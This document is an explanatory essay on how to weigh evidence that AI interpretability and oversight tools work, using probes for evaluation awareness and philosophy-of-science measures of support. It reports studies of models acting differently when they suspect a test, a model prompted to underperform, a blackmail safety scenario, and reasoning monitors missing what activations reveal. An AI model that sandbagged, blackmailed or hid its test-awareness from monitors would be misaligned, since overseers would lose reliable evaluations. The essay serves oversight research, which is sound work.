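# How to judge evidence that an interpretability or oversight method works

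## The methods, and the kinds of claim made for them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text a small piece at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. Engineers design that process but do not write the rules the network follows. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers can build a capable system without understanding its internal mechanisms. Without that understanding, it is hard to tell why a model gave a particular answer. Once a model is better at a task than the people who rely on it, they can no longer simply check its work.

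Interpretability methods are procedures for drawing conclusions about a model's internal workings from its weights, its internal states, or the effects of interfering with them. Oversight methods are ways for people or weaker models to judge or supervise a stronger model's work. Developers already use some of these methods to audit models before release, so it matters whether the methods work. The evidence comes from tests, but a good result doesn't by itself show that a method works. The result may be due to luck or a flaw in the test, it may reflect something everybody already knew, or a much cruder method might have done as well. Judging the evidence means asking which of these explanations the test has ruled out, and that requires a clear statement of what the method is claimed to do.

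### What goes in and what comes out

While a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways to interpret activations. Researchers can start with a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or they can take the network apart and then ask what each part does.

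A probe is a small classifier that people train on labeled activations to detect a concept chosen in advance. Once trained, it gives any new activation a score. The simplest kind subtracts the average activation for prompts that lack some property, μ₀, from the average for prompts that have it, μ₁, and scores a new activation h by its dot product with the resulting direction, (μ₁ − μ₀) · h. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave three language models problems such as 23 × 17 = and looked for the last digit of the answer (1, from 391) in the activation at the equals sign, just before the model writes anything.

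A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It takes an activation and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the quantity that training minimises as

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

Here a is the activation, φ(a) lists how much of each dictionary direction it contains, and ψ turns that list back into an activation. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises long lists, with λ setting the size of that penalty. The directions have no names, so a person or another model looks at the texts on which each one is active and writes a label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and found that directions for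 "ends in 91" were active.

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model. A researcher might feed the model "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and store the activations, then feed it "The Colosseum is in the city of" and replace one activation partway through with the matching one from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", the researcher has found a place where swapping one activation is enough to change the answer.

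Steering also intervenes in a run, but it does so by adding a direction to the activations or subtracting one. The researcher takes a direction v and a strength α, replaces the activation h with h + αv, and compares the resulting text with what the model writes without steering. For example, adding a direction for refusal makes a model refuse requests it would normally fulfill.

Some newer tools describe activations in words. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed is a pair of language models. One takes an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes ordinary English as taking the place of the SAE's dictionary. In one demonstration, researchers gave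 Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The tool's description of an activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the next line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers then changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The descriptions also referred to lines of text that were not in the prompt.

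Oversight methods mostly work with what a model writes. In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. For example, the judge might have to decide whether a character in a long novel lied, having read only the passages that each side chooses to quote. The output is the judge's verdict, and proponents hope that true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

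A weak supervisor is a person or a small model that labels examples for a stronger model to learn from. For example, a small model might label chess moves as good or bad and get some of them wrong. A larger model trains on those labels, and researchers then test its judgement on positions for which they know the right answer. The result is interesting if the larger model judges moves better than the small one, because people will be the weak supervisors when models surpass them.

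Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reasoning monitor, usually another language model, reads that text and returns a flag or a score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to look for passages in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test. In one of their safety tests, set in a fictional office, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. The model did not blackmail him. Its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, so a monitor had nothing to flag, but the description of its activations did mention a constructed scenario.

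### Five things that "it works" can mean

The weakest claim for an interpretability method is that some information is present in the activations. A probe that does well on new examples supports this claim but does not show that the model uses the information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a philosophical review, therefore treats probing as an upper bound on what a model could use. It can also be unclear which information the probe has detected. In 23 × 17, the product of the last digits is 3 × 7 = 21, which determines both the last digit of the answer and the carry, so a probe for the carry can succeed by detecting the product.

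Kumar and colleagues tested 1,620 combinations of model, layer and arithmetical quantity, and in 89% of them they could decode the quantity from unaltered activations. They then tested whether the activations form a definite geometric shape, whether that shape belongs to the quantity in question rather than a related one, and whether the model's output depends on it. They could judge the second of these in 1,330 cases, and only 46 of those passed every test. They reasonably regard that count as conservative, because a case has to meet every threshold, and a quantity that another one fully determines, like the last digit here, is almost certain to fail the second test.

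A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. Supporting it requires changing the activations and observing the output. The 2024 review describes experiments in which researchers altered how BERT, an early Google language model, encodes where a relative clause begins and ends. The review concludes from the effect on subject-verb agreement that BERT uses those boundaries. The same kind of experiment can fail where a probe succeeds. *Representation Without Control* (2026) concerns the realization effect, the finding that people take different risks after cashing in a loss than after a loss that exists only on paper. The relevant distinction could be read from the activations of Gemma, another Google model, but steering did not give control over the model's answers.

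An even stronger claim is that a method has found the mechanism that produces the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then an intervention at that layer affects refusal on the prompts in the test. Neither result shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because other components might do the same job and the effect might disappear when someone tries a new way of getting round the refusal.

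One can also claim merely that a method helps with a task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors a model with a deliberately trained flaw, and auditors with access to the activation descriptions found the root cause more often than those without. Such a claim can be true even if many of the descriptions are wrong. Joshi and colleagues discuss the view of Neel Nanda and others that interpretability researchers should stop searching for true internal variables and judge their methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks. They reply that success on a practice task matters for the real goal only if the test has ruled out internal explanations that would lead to success on the practice task but failure at the real goal. Both sides seem to be right about different claims. We can show that a method helped on one audit without explaining how it works, but to claim that it will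 help on the next model, we need some reason to think that whatever made it work will still be there.

The last kind of claim is that a method detects something reliably enough to act on. This claim concerns how often the method misses a real case and how often it raises a false alarm, at a fixed threshold and on the kind of input it will meet in practice. For oversight methods, the claims that matter are mostly this one and the claim that the method helps. A debate, for example, helps if the judge decides correctly more often with it than without it, which can be tested without knowing what happens inside the debaters.

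The five claims do not form a single sequence in which each builds on the last. A probe could be an excellent alarm even if the model never uses the direction the probe measures, as long as that direction and the behaviour keep occurring together. A researcher may also know exactly how a model performs a computation and have no practical use for that knowledge.

### How one probe result came to carry several claims

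Safety tests lose much of their value if a model behaves differently in a test than in ordinary use, so researchers want to know whether models can tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes to detect it in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using six training sets and all 80 layers, and kept the best layer for each set. The top probe reached an AUROC of 0.829, where AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probe they chose for further work, because it generalized best to other datasets, scored 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. The researchers chose the layers using the same dataset that these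 scores come from, so the probes' scores are probably slightly inflated, though not by enough to explain their lead over the baselines.

This is decent evidence that something in the activations beyond prompt length or punctuation separates the two sets of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues infer that models "internally represent this distinction", present the probes as a way to see how models perceive their situation, and propose them for live monitoring. These conclusions go further than the evidence because they imply that models use the distinction and that the probes detect it reliably.

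The researchers tested whether the model uses the representation that the probe detects. The model answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, and 15.6% when prompted to underperform. If the probe's direction mattered to this behaviour, steering along it should have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it recovered less than 5%. Adding a short statement about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, so the behaviour could change. The researchers suspect that the model does not use this representation when it underperforms on these questions, and their data support this, at least for the few steering strengths they tried.

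An AUROC is not the error rate of a live monitor. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the probe's scores for test prompts and deployment prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.829, a threshold that catches about 75% of tests would also flag about 25% of ordinary conversations. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are tests, the probe would catch about 75 of them and raise nearly 2,500 false alarms. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more tests.

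Even the claim of presence is less secure than it looks, because test prompts tend to be multiple-choice questions and tidy word problems, while real users write more loosely. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe marked as tests often had more structure, and that it wrongly marked real requests that resembled benchmark mathematics. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from whether a prompt was a test. She trained a probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests of similar length, then had a language model rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. When the rewriting changed only the tone, making it formal and academic, the figure was about zero.

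Devbunova showed that the usual way of building such a probe can produce this mistake, but not that the 2025 probe makes it, because she used her own probes on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When she trained on data in which tests and ordinary requests each came in both formats, errors on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. She takes this as a sign that the probe had learned the underlying concept, but it may instead have learned to recognise the dialogue dataset from which she took her informal "test" prompts. Those prompts were opening lines, and a single opening line need not contain anything that marks it as a test.

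Another approach is to match the training prompts more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic, which differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. This controls for format but does not show whether the probe responds to being in a test or to any mention of one. This is a realistic concern. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their activation descriptions to 50 ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions flagged two for evaluation awareness, and in both the user was designing an evaluation.

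Claims that go beyond what was measured are common in interpretability research. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with what each procedure could establish, and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than the findings. Some researchers do limit their claims to what they measured. Slava Chalnev built an independent version of the natural language autoencoder, and its descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. A description can identify an activation without being a good account of it, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took the result mainly as confirmation that the training loop worked, and that ordinary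 probes were better at classifying the same activations.

### What would count against a claim

The simplest protection against this kind of drift is to write down, for each claim, a result that would count as evidence against it. For an evaluation-awareness probe, the list might look like this.

| Claim | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The information is present | The probe does no better than chance once test and ordinary prompts match in format, length and topic |
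| The model uses it | Removing the direction leaves behaviour unchanged, although other interventions do change it |
| This is the mechanism | The behaviour survives through other components, or the same direction also shifts unrelated behaviour |
| The probe helps with a task | Auditors without the probe find as many problems in the same time |
| The probe is a reliable alarm | It misses too many cases, or raises too many false alarms, on real traffic |

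Unless researchers have in mind a result that would count against their method, they can read almost any outcome as support. Nguyen and colleagues ran their probe on four existing tests for deception. It marked 100% of the prompts in one test as test-like, which they read as a warning that the test looks artificial to models. It marked 37% in another, and they offered the hypothesis that those prompts are short and close to real life. Both readings are plausible. But if a high score means that the model has recognised the test and a low score means that the test is realistic, the scores cannot show that the probe is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool more strictly. Because nobody can observe what a model believes about its situation, they made changes that should raise or lower the measured awareness, such as rewriting a scenario to be more realistic, and found that it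 moved as predicted. A tool that only registers how artificial a text looks might well have passed the realism check too, so the result rules out some explanations but doesn't establish that the tool measures awareness.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, turn the demand into three criteria. An interpretability claim should be falsifiable, so that a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that the method identifies the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances. It should also be predictive, stating what will happen under untested conditions. They rate four families of methods, including probes and SAEs, and find none that meets all three criteria, though these ratings are a position paper's judgements, not measurements. Probes get full marks only for reproducibility, which can be worth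 little by itself. In Devbunova's experiment, the standard probe made its mistake on 94% to 95% of the rewritten requests at every layer she reports.

Their main example is about translation. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but the Spanish one has to, and the model chose the masculine. The question is whether it did so because the person is a doctor. Suppose that researchers find a single neuron whose activity determines whether the model writes the masculine "el". Suppose also, for simplicity, that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron is then active for exactly the sentences about doctors, which are also exactly the sentences about men. It could be responding to the person being a doctor, which would be bias, but it could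 equally be responding to the person being male, which would not.

More data of the same kind cannot show whether the neuron responds to the profession or to male gender. Researchers need new inputs for which the two readings predict different results. If the neuron responds to the profession, it will be active on a sentence about a doctor who is clearly a woman and inactive on one about a male gardener. If it responds to male gender, the results will be reversed. The answer also affects whether to suppress the neuron, because doing so might remove a prejudice from the translations if it responds to the profession, but would damage the model's ability to translate sentences about men correctly if it responds to gender.

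## How much a successful result supports a method

We can judge a whole method the same way we judge the two readings of the translation neuron. A good result supports the claim that a method works if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. How much more likely depends on what people already know about the method, the models and the test.

### Support depends on background knowledge

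Philosophers of science express this idea with probabilities. Let h be the claim, for example that a tool can find hidden behaviours in models, and let e be the result of a test.

- p(h) is the probability of the claim before the test.
- p(e|h) is the probability of that result if the tool works as claimed.
- p(e|not-h) is the probability of that result if the tool does not work as claimed.
- p(e) is the probability of the result for someone who does not yet know whether the tool works.

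All four take background knowledge for granted, and they can change when it changes. On the usual account, e supports h when it meets the relevance condition:

p(e|h) > p(e)

Since p(e) is an average of p(e|h) and p(e|not-h), weighted by the probabilities of h and not-h, the condition holds exactly when p(e|h) is greater than p(e|not-h). It also holds exactly when learning e makes h more probable.

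If everyone was certain of the result beforehand, p(e) is 1 and p(e|h) cannot exceed it. Imagine a tool that examines a model whose developers trained it to refuse requests for weapons, and reports that the model tends to refuse. The report is correct, but it gives the tool almost no support. (Whether the timing of a prediction matters is a separate question.)

Background knowledge can even turn an apparent success into evidence against a claim. The philosopher Sprenger, in *Confirmation and Induction*, retells an example by the statistician I. J. Good. A birdwatcher knows that she lives in one of two worlds. The first contains 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second contains 1,000 black ravens, one raven that is not black and a million other birds. She picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. That outcome is about ten times as probable in the second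 world, so it is evidence that not all ravens are black.

A tester who already has good reason to worry about leaked answers should worry more after a tool gets a perfect score. Suppose the tool's developers say it is right 80% of the time, and it gets ten answers out of ten. A tool with that accuracy would get a perfect score only about 11% of the time, while a tool that had somehow received the answers would get one every time.

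To measure how strongly a result supports a claim, many philosophers and statisticians use the likelihood ratio:

p(e|h) / p(e|not-h)

Multiplying the odds on h before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Statisticians also use a ratio of this form, called a Bayes factor, to compare h with one particular rival. That is an important difference from comparing h with everything that could be true if h is false.

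### Eight models out of ten

Suppose a team trains ten models and plants a behaviour in each, so that it knows the right answers. A tool examines each model and picks its behaviour from a list of 14. The tool is right about eight of them.

The tool may work as claimed, which we take to mean a hit rate of 0.8. It may be guessing at random, with a hit rate of 1/14. Or it may only repeat what anybody could infer from transcripts of conversations with the models, which we assume gives a hit rate of 0.7. If the ten models are independent trials, the probability of exactly eight successes at a hit rate r is 45 × r⁸ × (1 − r)², where 45 is the number of ways to choose eight models out of ten.

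| Explanation | Hit rate | Probability of 8 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works as claimed | 0.8 | 0.302 |
| It repeats what a transcript reader could infer | 0.7 | 0.233 |
| It guesses at random | 1/14 | 0.000000026 |

Dividing the top figure by the bottom one gives a likelihood ratio of about 11 million against guessing, which almost rules guessing out. Against the transcript reader, the ratio is only about 1.3. Someone who ignored guessing and initially considered the other two explanations equally probable would now put the tool's chances at 56%, up from 50%.

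To calculate the likelihood ratio against not-h, we need a single value for p(e|not-h), so we have to say how probable each rival is if the tool doesn't work as claimed. If the two rivals are equally probable, p(e|not-h) is the average of 0.233 and practically zero, or about 0.117, and the ratio is about 2.6.

That is twice the ratio against the transcript reader alone, but the tool is no better at beating the transcript reader. The ratio doubled only because some of the weight went to guessing, which the result has ruled out. With 99% of the weight on guessing and 1% on the transcript reader, the same eight successes give a ratio of about 129. A developer could therefore make a modest result look impressive by comparing the tool mainly with an explanation that nobody was inclined to believe. How much the result supports the tool depends on the comparison with the strongest plausible rival,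 which here is the transcript reader.

The word "plausible" is needed because one can always invent a rival that fits the data perfectly. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Mayo (2025) quotes the statistician Barnard's remark that there is always the hypothesis that things had to turn out as they did. That hypothesis gives the eight successes a probability of 1, about three times the probability they have if the tool works. Nobody should take it seriously, since someone could have proposed a version of it for any score, but the ratio alone doesn't exclude it. To exclude it, we need either a judgement about how probable it was beforehand or a rule against hypotheses constructed to fit the data.

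The team could get stronger evidence against the transcript reader in two ways. The first is to test more models. If the tool got 80 out of 100, the ratio would rise from 1.3 to about 13. The second is to choose models whose transcripts reveal less. If a reader could identify only 30% of the behaviours, eight successes out of ten would give a ratio of about 209. With the original kind of model, the team would need to test about 208 models, at the same rate of success, to reach that ratio. The figures for the reader are invented, and only an experiment with transcript readers can supply real ones.

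### Popper's measure of corroboration

So far we have treated evidence as something that makes a claim more probable. Karl Popper, who put testing at the centre of his philosophy of science, thought scientists instead want informative claims that have survived serious attempts to prove them wrong. He called the support a claim gains by surviving such attempts corroboration. A claim can be very probable just because it is uninformative. For example, "The tool will sometimes be right" is nearly certain to be true, but it is too vague to be much use.

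In the 1950s he proposed a formula for it. With its terms slightly rearranged, and in the notation of Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, it reads:

c(h, e) = (p(e|h) − p(e)) / (p(e) + (1 − p(h)) × p(e|h))

The numerator is positive exactly when the result meets the relevance condition. If the result refutes the claim, p(e|h) is zero and the score is −1. If the result proves the claim, the score is 1 − p(h), so a claim that was less probable beforehand scores higher. This fits Popper's idea that an improbable claim has more content and is easier to test.

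In the invented example, if the claim that the tool works has a probability of 0.5 and each of its two rivals has 0.25, then p(e) is about 0.21 and the claim's score is about 0.26. Suppose a bolder claim, that the tool would do equally well on any language model, has a probability of only 0.1. A result of eight out of ten is just as likely under this claim, so only p(h) changes in the formula. The score is then about 0.19, so the bolder claim gets less credit even though it is riskier.

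Sprenger shows that, with p(e|h) and p(e) fixed, Popper's score always rises with the prior probability of the claim, except where the result proves the claim outright and no measure of corroboration is needed. So in practice a claim's boldness never adds to its score, although rewarding boldness was one of the formula's main purposes. *Popper’s measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) also points out that the measure is inapplicable to universal claims, such as claims about all models, if, as Popper argued, their logical probability is always zero.

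One might hope that a better formula would solve the problem. Sprenger proves that no formula of this general kind can. He makes three demands:

- The score depends only on p(e|h), p(e) and p(h).
- Of two claims that cannot both be true, the one that predicts the result better gets the higher score. It counts as predicting better if it makes the result at least as probable as the other claim does and its denial makes the result no more probable than the other's denial does, with a real difference in at least one of these respects.
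- A less probable claim can at least sometimes do as well as a more probable one that gave the result the same probability.

An example shows why they conflict. A result has a probability of 0.8 if either of two incompatible claims is true, and 0.2 if neither is. Before the result, the cautious claim had a probability of 0.4 and the bold one 0.1. If the cautious claim is false, the probability of the result drops to 0.3. If the bold claim is false, it drops only to about 0.47, because the cautious claim may still be true. The cautious claim therefore does better on predictive success. Sprenger proves that this happens whenever the third demand would have to apply, so the bold claim can never benefit from that demand.

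He reaches a similar result by assuming instead that adding irrelevant data doesn't change the score and that adding an untested, unrelated claim to a tested one never raises it. Anyone who accepts both assumptions and wants a score that depends only on the three probabilities has to give up the idea that a claim can score higher for being bold.

Sprenger suspects that the problem comes from lumping all the alternatives to a claim together as not-h. If someone tests whether a coin is fair and gets 53% heads, it shouldn't matter how badly the data fit a coin that nearly always lands heads. He suggests that perhaps we should compare a claim with the best-performing alternative, but he leaves the details to later work. The 8-out-of-10 example supports his suggestion. The ratio rose from 1.3 to 129 when a hopeless alternative got most of the weight, and comparing the tool only with the transcript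 reader would have prevented that.

### Severe tests

Popper also held that his score means nothing unless the data come from a sincere attempt to refute the claim, and he did not think anyone could put sincerity into a formula. Mayo replaces sincerity with a probability that testers can often calculate. On her account, data are evidence for a claim only if the claim agrees with them and would very probably have done less well in the test if it were false. The probability of this worse result is the severity with which the claim has passed.

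We can calculate how severe a test different claims about the tool's hit rate have passed. For the claim that the hit rate is above 0.7, for example, we work out how often a tool with a hit rate of exactly 0.7 would get fewer than eight right.

| Claim | Chance of 8 or more if the hit rate were only this value | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The hit rate is above 1/14 | about 1 in 37 million | practically 1 |
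| The hit rate is above 0.5 | 5% | 0.95 |
| The hit rate is above 0.6 | 17% | 0.83 |
| The hit rate is above 0.7 | 38% | 0.62 |
| The hit rate is above 0.8 | 68% | 0.32 |

The eight successes severely test the claim that the tool does better than guessing, but they hardly test the claim that it does better than a transcript reader, who would do at least as well in 38% of such tests. For this reason Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, insists that severity belongs to a claim together with a test and its data. We can't judge how severe a benchmark is without specifying which claim it is meant to support.

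A claim can be probably true without having passed a severe test. In Mayo's example, a student called Isaac, chosen at random from a suburb where 95% of students are ready for college, gets a low score on a test of readiness. Suppose 30% of ready students score that low, against 60% of those who are not ready. The score is evidence against Isaac's readiness, but the probability that he is ready is still about 90%, because it started at 95%. Mayo would deny that Isaac has passed any serious test. A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them on evidence, can agree that the score counts against him and still think he is probably ready. The distinction matters in practice for safety tools. A laboratory with a good record may have reason to trust its next tool before testing it, but that trust is not a test result, and outsiders may not share it.

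Mayo's sharpest complaint is that the best-tested claim can still be barely tested. She is responding to some of Popper's followers, among them the philosopher Alan Musgrave, who hold that it is reasonable to believe whichever claim has best survived serious criticism so far. The first claim that anyone tests is automatically the best tested, and to remain so it only has to be slightly less badly tested than its competitors. If the only tool for finding hidden behaviours had passed one easy test, the claim that it works would be the best-tested claim of its kind, but that would not be a good reason to rely on it.

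She also objects that the relevance condition makes support too easy to get. For example, the team could extend its claim to say that the tool finds planted behaviours *and* will find goals that arise by accident in ordinary training. The addition doesn't change the probability of the eight successes, so if they support the original claim, they also support the combined one. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunctions. Using the likelihood ratio reduces the problem. If the addition is as likely as not and independent of the rest, the combined claim gets a ratio of about 1.7, compared with 2.6 for the original. But 1.7 still counts as support, even though the team tested only half of the combined claim. Mayo argues in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018), a chapter of her book on statistical inference, that we should give no credit to the parts of a theory that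 the test couldn't have shown to be false. Defenders of the relevance condition reply, correctly, that the added half gets no support by itself, but readers of a paper on a safety tool may not separate the halves.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

All these calculations need a list of the ways a claim could be false, and that list is never complete. In the example, suppose the team planted each behaviour by training the model on documents describing it. The tool might be detecting traces of those documents in the activations rather than anything that drives the behaviour. It could then have a hit rate of 0.8 on these ten models and fail completely on a model that acquired a similar behaviour in some other way.

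The eight successes are equally probable under this explanation and under the claim that the tool works, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance* makes the general point that data can't help anyone choose between two models that predict it equally well. But until somebody thinks of the documents, this explanation is missing from the table, and the ratio of 2.6 seems to compare the claim with every way it could be false.

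Popper knew that even if the existing rivals to a claim don't predict a result, the result might still be probable if the claim were false. "The claim is false" covers every possible alternative, including those nobody has yet imagined. Philosophers call this collection the catchall. Bayesians need a probability for the result given the catchall, and it is hard to see where they could get one.

Mayo's answer is to test smaller claims. In her account, "h is false" means that a particular error is present, not that one of all conceivable alternatives is true. A team can test whether the tool depends on transcripts by removing them, and whether it depends on traces of the training documents by planting behaviours without using documents. If the tool still succeeds where that error would very probably have made it fail, the team has good evidence that the error is absent. That evidence will still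 hold if theories about what the tool detects later change.

Mayo accepts the drawback that no large claim passes severely as a whole while parts of it remain untested. A team that has ruled out transcripts and documents as explanations for its tool's success can report that, but can't yet claim that the tool reads a model's goals.

This seems the right way to proceed, but somebody still has to think of the errors worth testing. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, made comparisons with prompt length and special characters, but not with the benchmark format that confounded Devbunova's probe results. Mayo has a useful suggestion for finding such gaps, which is to deliberately construct a different explanation that fits all the data from the tests a claim has already passed. The explanation needn't be credible. If it fits, it points to a part of the claim that the existing tests have not examined,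 and so to a new test.

### The Bayesian reply

Mayo directs much of her criticism at tests that use Bayes factors. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (2022), which she criticizes, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers agree with Popper and Mayo that severe testing matters, but think Bayesians can explain why at least as well.

They consider a test severe when the claim makes specific, risky predictions. They use an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One weather theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of wet and dry days fit the vaguer prediction and only one fits the exact one. If both come true, the exact prediction is far more impressive. They object that Mayo's two conditions do not require a claim to be specific.

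A Bayes factor does take specificity into account. Suppose we replace the claim that the tool has a hit rate of 0.8 with the vague claim that its hit rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. All eleven possible scores are then equally probable, so the probability of eight out of ten is 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 0.233 for the transcript reader. The Bayes factor therefore favours the transcript reader over the vague claim by about 2.6, whereas it favours the specific claim over the transcript reader by 1.3. This recovers some of what Popper wanted, because a claim that predicts a narrow range of results gives each of them a higher probability, and so is better supported if the result falls in that range. Sprenger's impossibility results still hold, because they compare claims that gave the result the same probability.

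Van Dongen and colleagues argue that the value of severity lies in test design. Before running a test, one can calculate how far the Bayes factor is likely to move from 1 in either direction, which they measure by the expected size of its logarithm. A test is severe when this figure is high. Choosing models whose transcripts reveal little raises it, because the tool and the transcript reader then predict very different scores.

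They also argue that nobody can say how severe a test is without naming the alternatives. Their example is the claim that 90% of swans are white. One white swan is decisive if the alternative is that all swans are black, but if the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white, it is very weak evidence and we need a large sample. Mayo uses the same example to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The white swan gives an infinite Bayes factor for "90% are white" over "all are black", but it does almost nothing to rule out 30%, 60% or any other figure. A comparison with one rival hypothesis is weak evidence when the two hypotheses don't cover all the possibilities.

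The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Van Dongen and colleagues want comparisons with the most plausible and best-tested competitors, which excludes black swans. Mayo wants every relevant percentage ruled out. Both would reject a ratio of 11 million against random guessing as proof that the tool works, and would ask how the tool compares with the transcript reader.

### One experiment, two judgements

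The schools mainly disagree about whether the plan of an experiment affects the evidence once the data are in. Most Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, according to which all the evidence about the hypotheses lies in the probability of the observed data under each one. Results that could have occurred but didn't are then irrelevant. Mayo considers them essential, because severity depends on what would probably have happened if the claim were false.

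Two hypothetical teams test the same tool on the same ten models in the same order. The tool identifies the behaviour in three of the first five models and in all of the last five. One team had decided in advance to test ten models. The other had planned to check its score after each model from the fifth onwards and stop as soon as the score reached 80%, or after the tenth model regardless. Both teams report a score of eight out of ten.

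The Bayes factor against the transcript reader is 1.3 for both teams. Van Dongen and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian assessment stays the same whether or not the team stopped when it liked the score. The two plans differ in severity, however. A transcript reader would reach 80% in 38% of tests under the fixed plan and in 58% under the flexible plan, which gives more opportunities to stop on a lucky run. Mayo would therefore count the second team's result as weaker evidence.

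The Bayesian can reasonably argue that the same ten answers from the same tool should mean the same thing, whatever the team would have done if the answers had been different. Mayo can reasonably reply that a procedure is a poor guide to which tools are good if it gives a bad tool good scores more than half the time. Whether the stopping rule matters depends largely on the question. Someone deciding what to believe about this tool can ignore it if they have honest probabilities for the tool's rivals. But if they have to set a rule for accepting evidence from many developers, some of whom want their tools to pass, they have good reason to care how often bad tools would get through.

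Selective reporting is a related problem. A team tries five versions of the tool, each on ten fresh models, and publishes only the best score, eight out of ten. Even if all five versions do no better than a transcript reader, at least one will score eight or more about 91% of the time. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) argues that this kind of data dredging doesn't change the Bayes factor, so a Bayes factor can't provide severity in Mayo's sense. That holds for the published score taken alone, which still gives a Bayes factor of 1.3.

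A Bayesian who knows about the other four versions, however, would treat the eight as the *best of five* scores. If all five versions had a hit rate of 0.8, the best score would be exactly eight only about 9% of the time, because at least one version would usually do better. If all five only matched the transcript reader, it would happen about 36% of the time. The result therefore favours the second possibility by about four to one. Mayo and the Bayesian would then both regard the published success as poor evidence, but neither could reach that judgement unless the team disclosed how many versions it had tried.

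## Predictions fixed in advance and explanations fitted afterwards

A team that publishes only the best of five scores has weaker evidence than its ten models would otherwise provide, because of how it arrived at the result. Explanations raise the same problem. A researcher can state a hypothesis and then check it against new results, which philosophers call prediction, or look at the results first and find a hypothesis that fits them, which they call accommodation. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a correct prediction is stronger evidence for a hypothesis than an equally good fit to known results.

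Suppose a researcher wants to label a direction in an SAE. She reads the 20 texts on which the direction is most active, finds that they all contain an apology, and labels it "apologies". She then takes ten pairs of new texts. The direction is active on one text in each pair, and she uses the label to guess which. She gets all ten right, so the label fits the new texts as well as the old ones.

### Whether the order matters

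On the simplest view, a result supports a hypothesis more strongly if nobody knew the result when the researcher proposed the hypothesis. This explains some common reactions, such as one that Mayo (1996) recalls in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*. After the World Trade Center bombing in 1993, 19 callers claimed responsibility, but few people took them seriously because they called only after the first news reports.

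But suppose a colleague had measured the direction's activity on the fresh texts a year earlier and left the numbers in a file that the researcher never opened. The results would no longer be new, but her ten correct guesses would seem just as impressive. Scientists also counted Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity, although astronomers knew about the orbit's peculiarities long before he proposed the theory.

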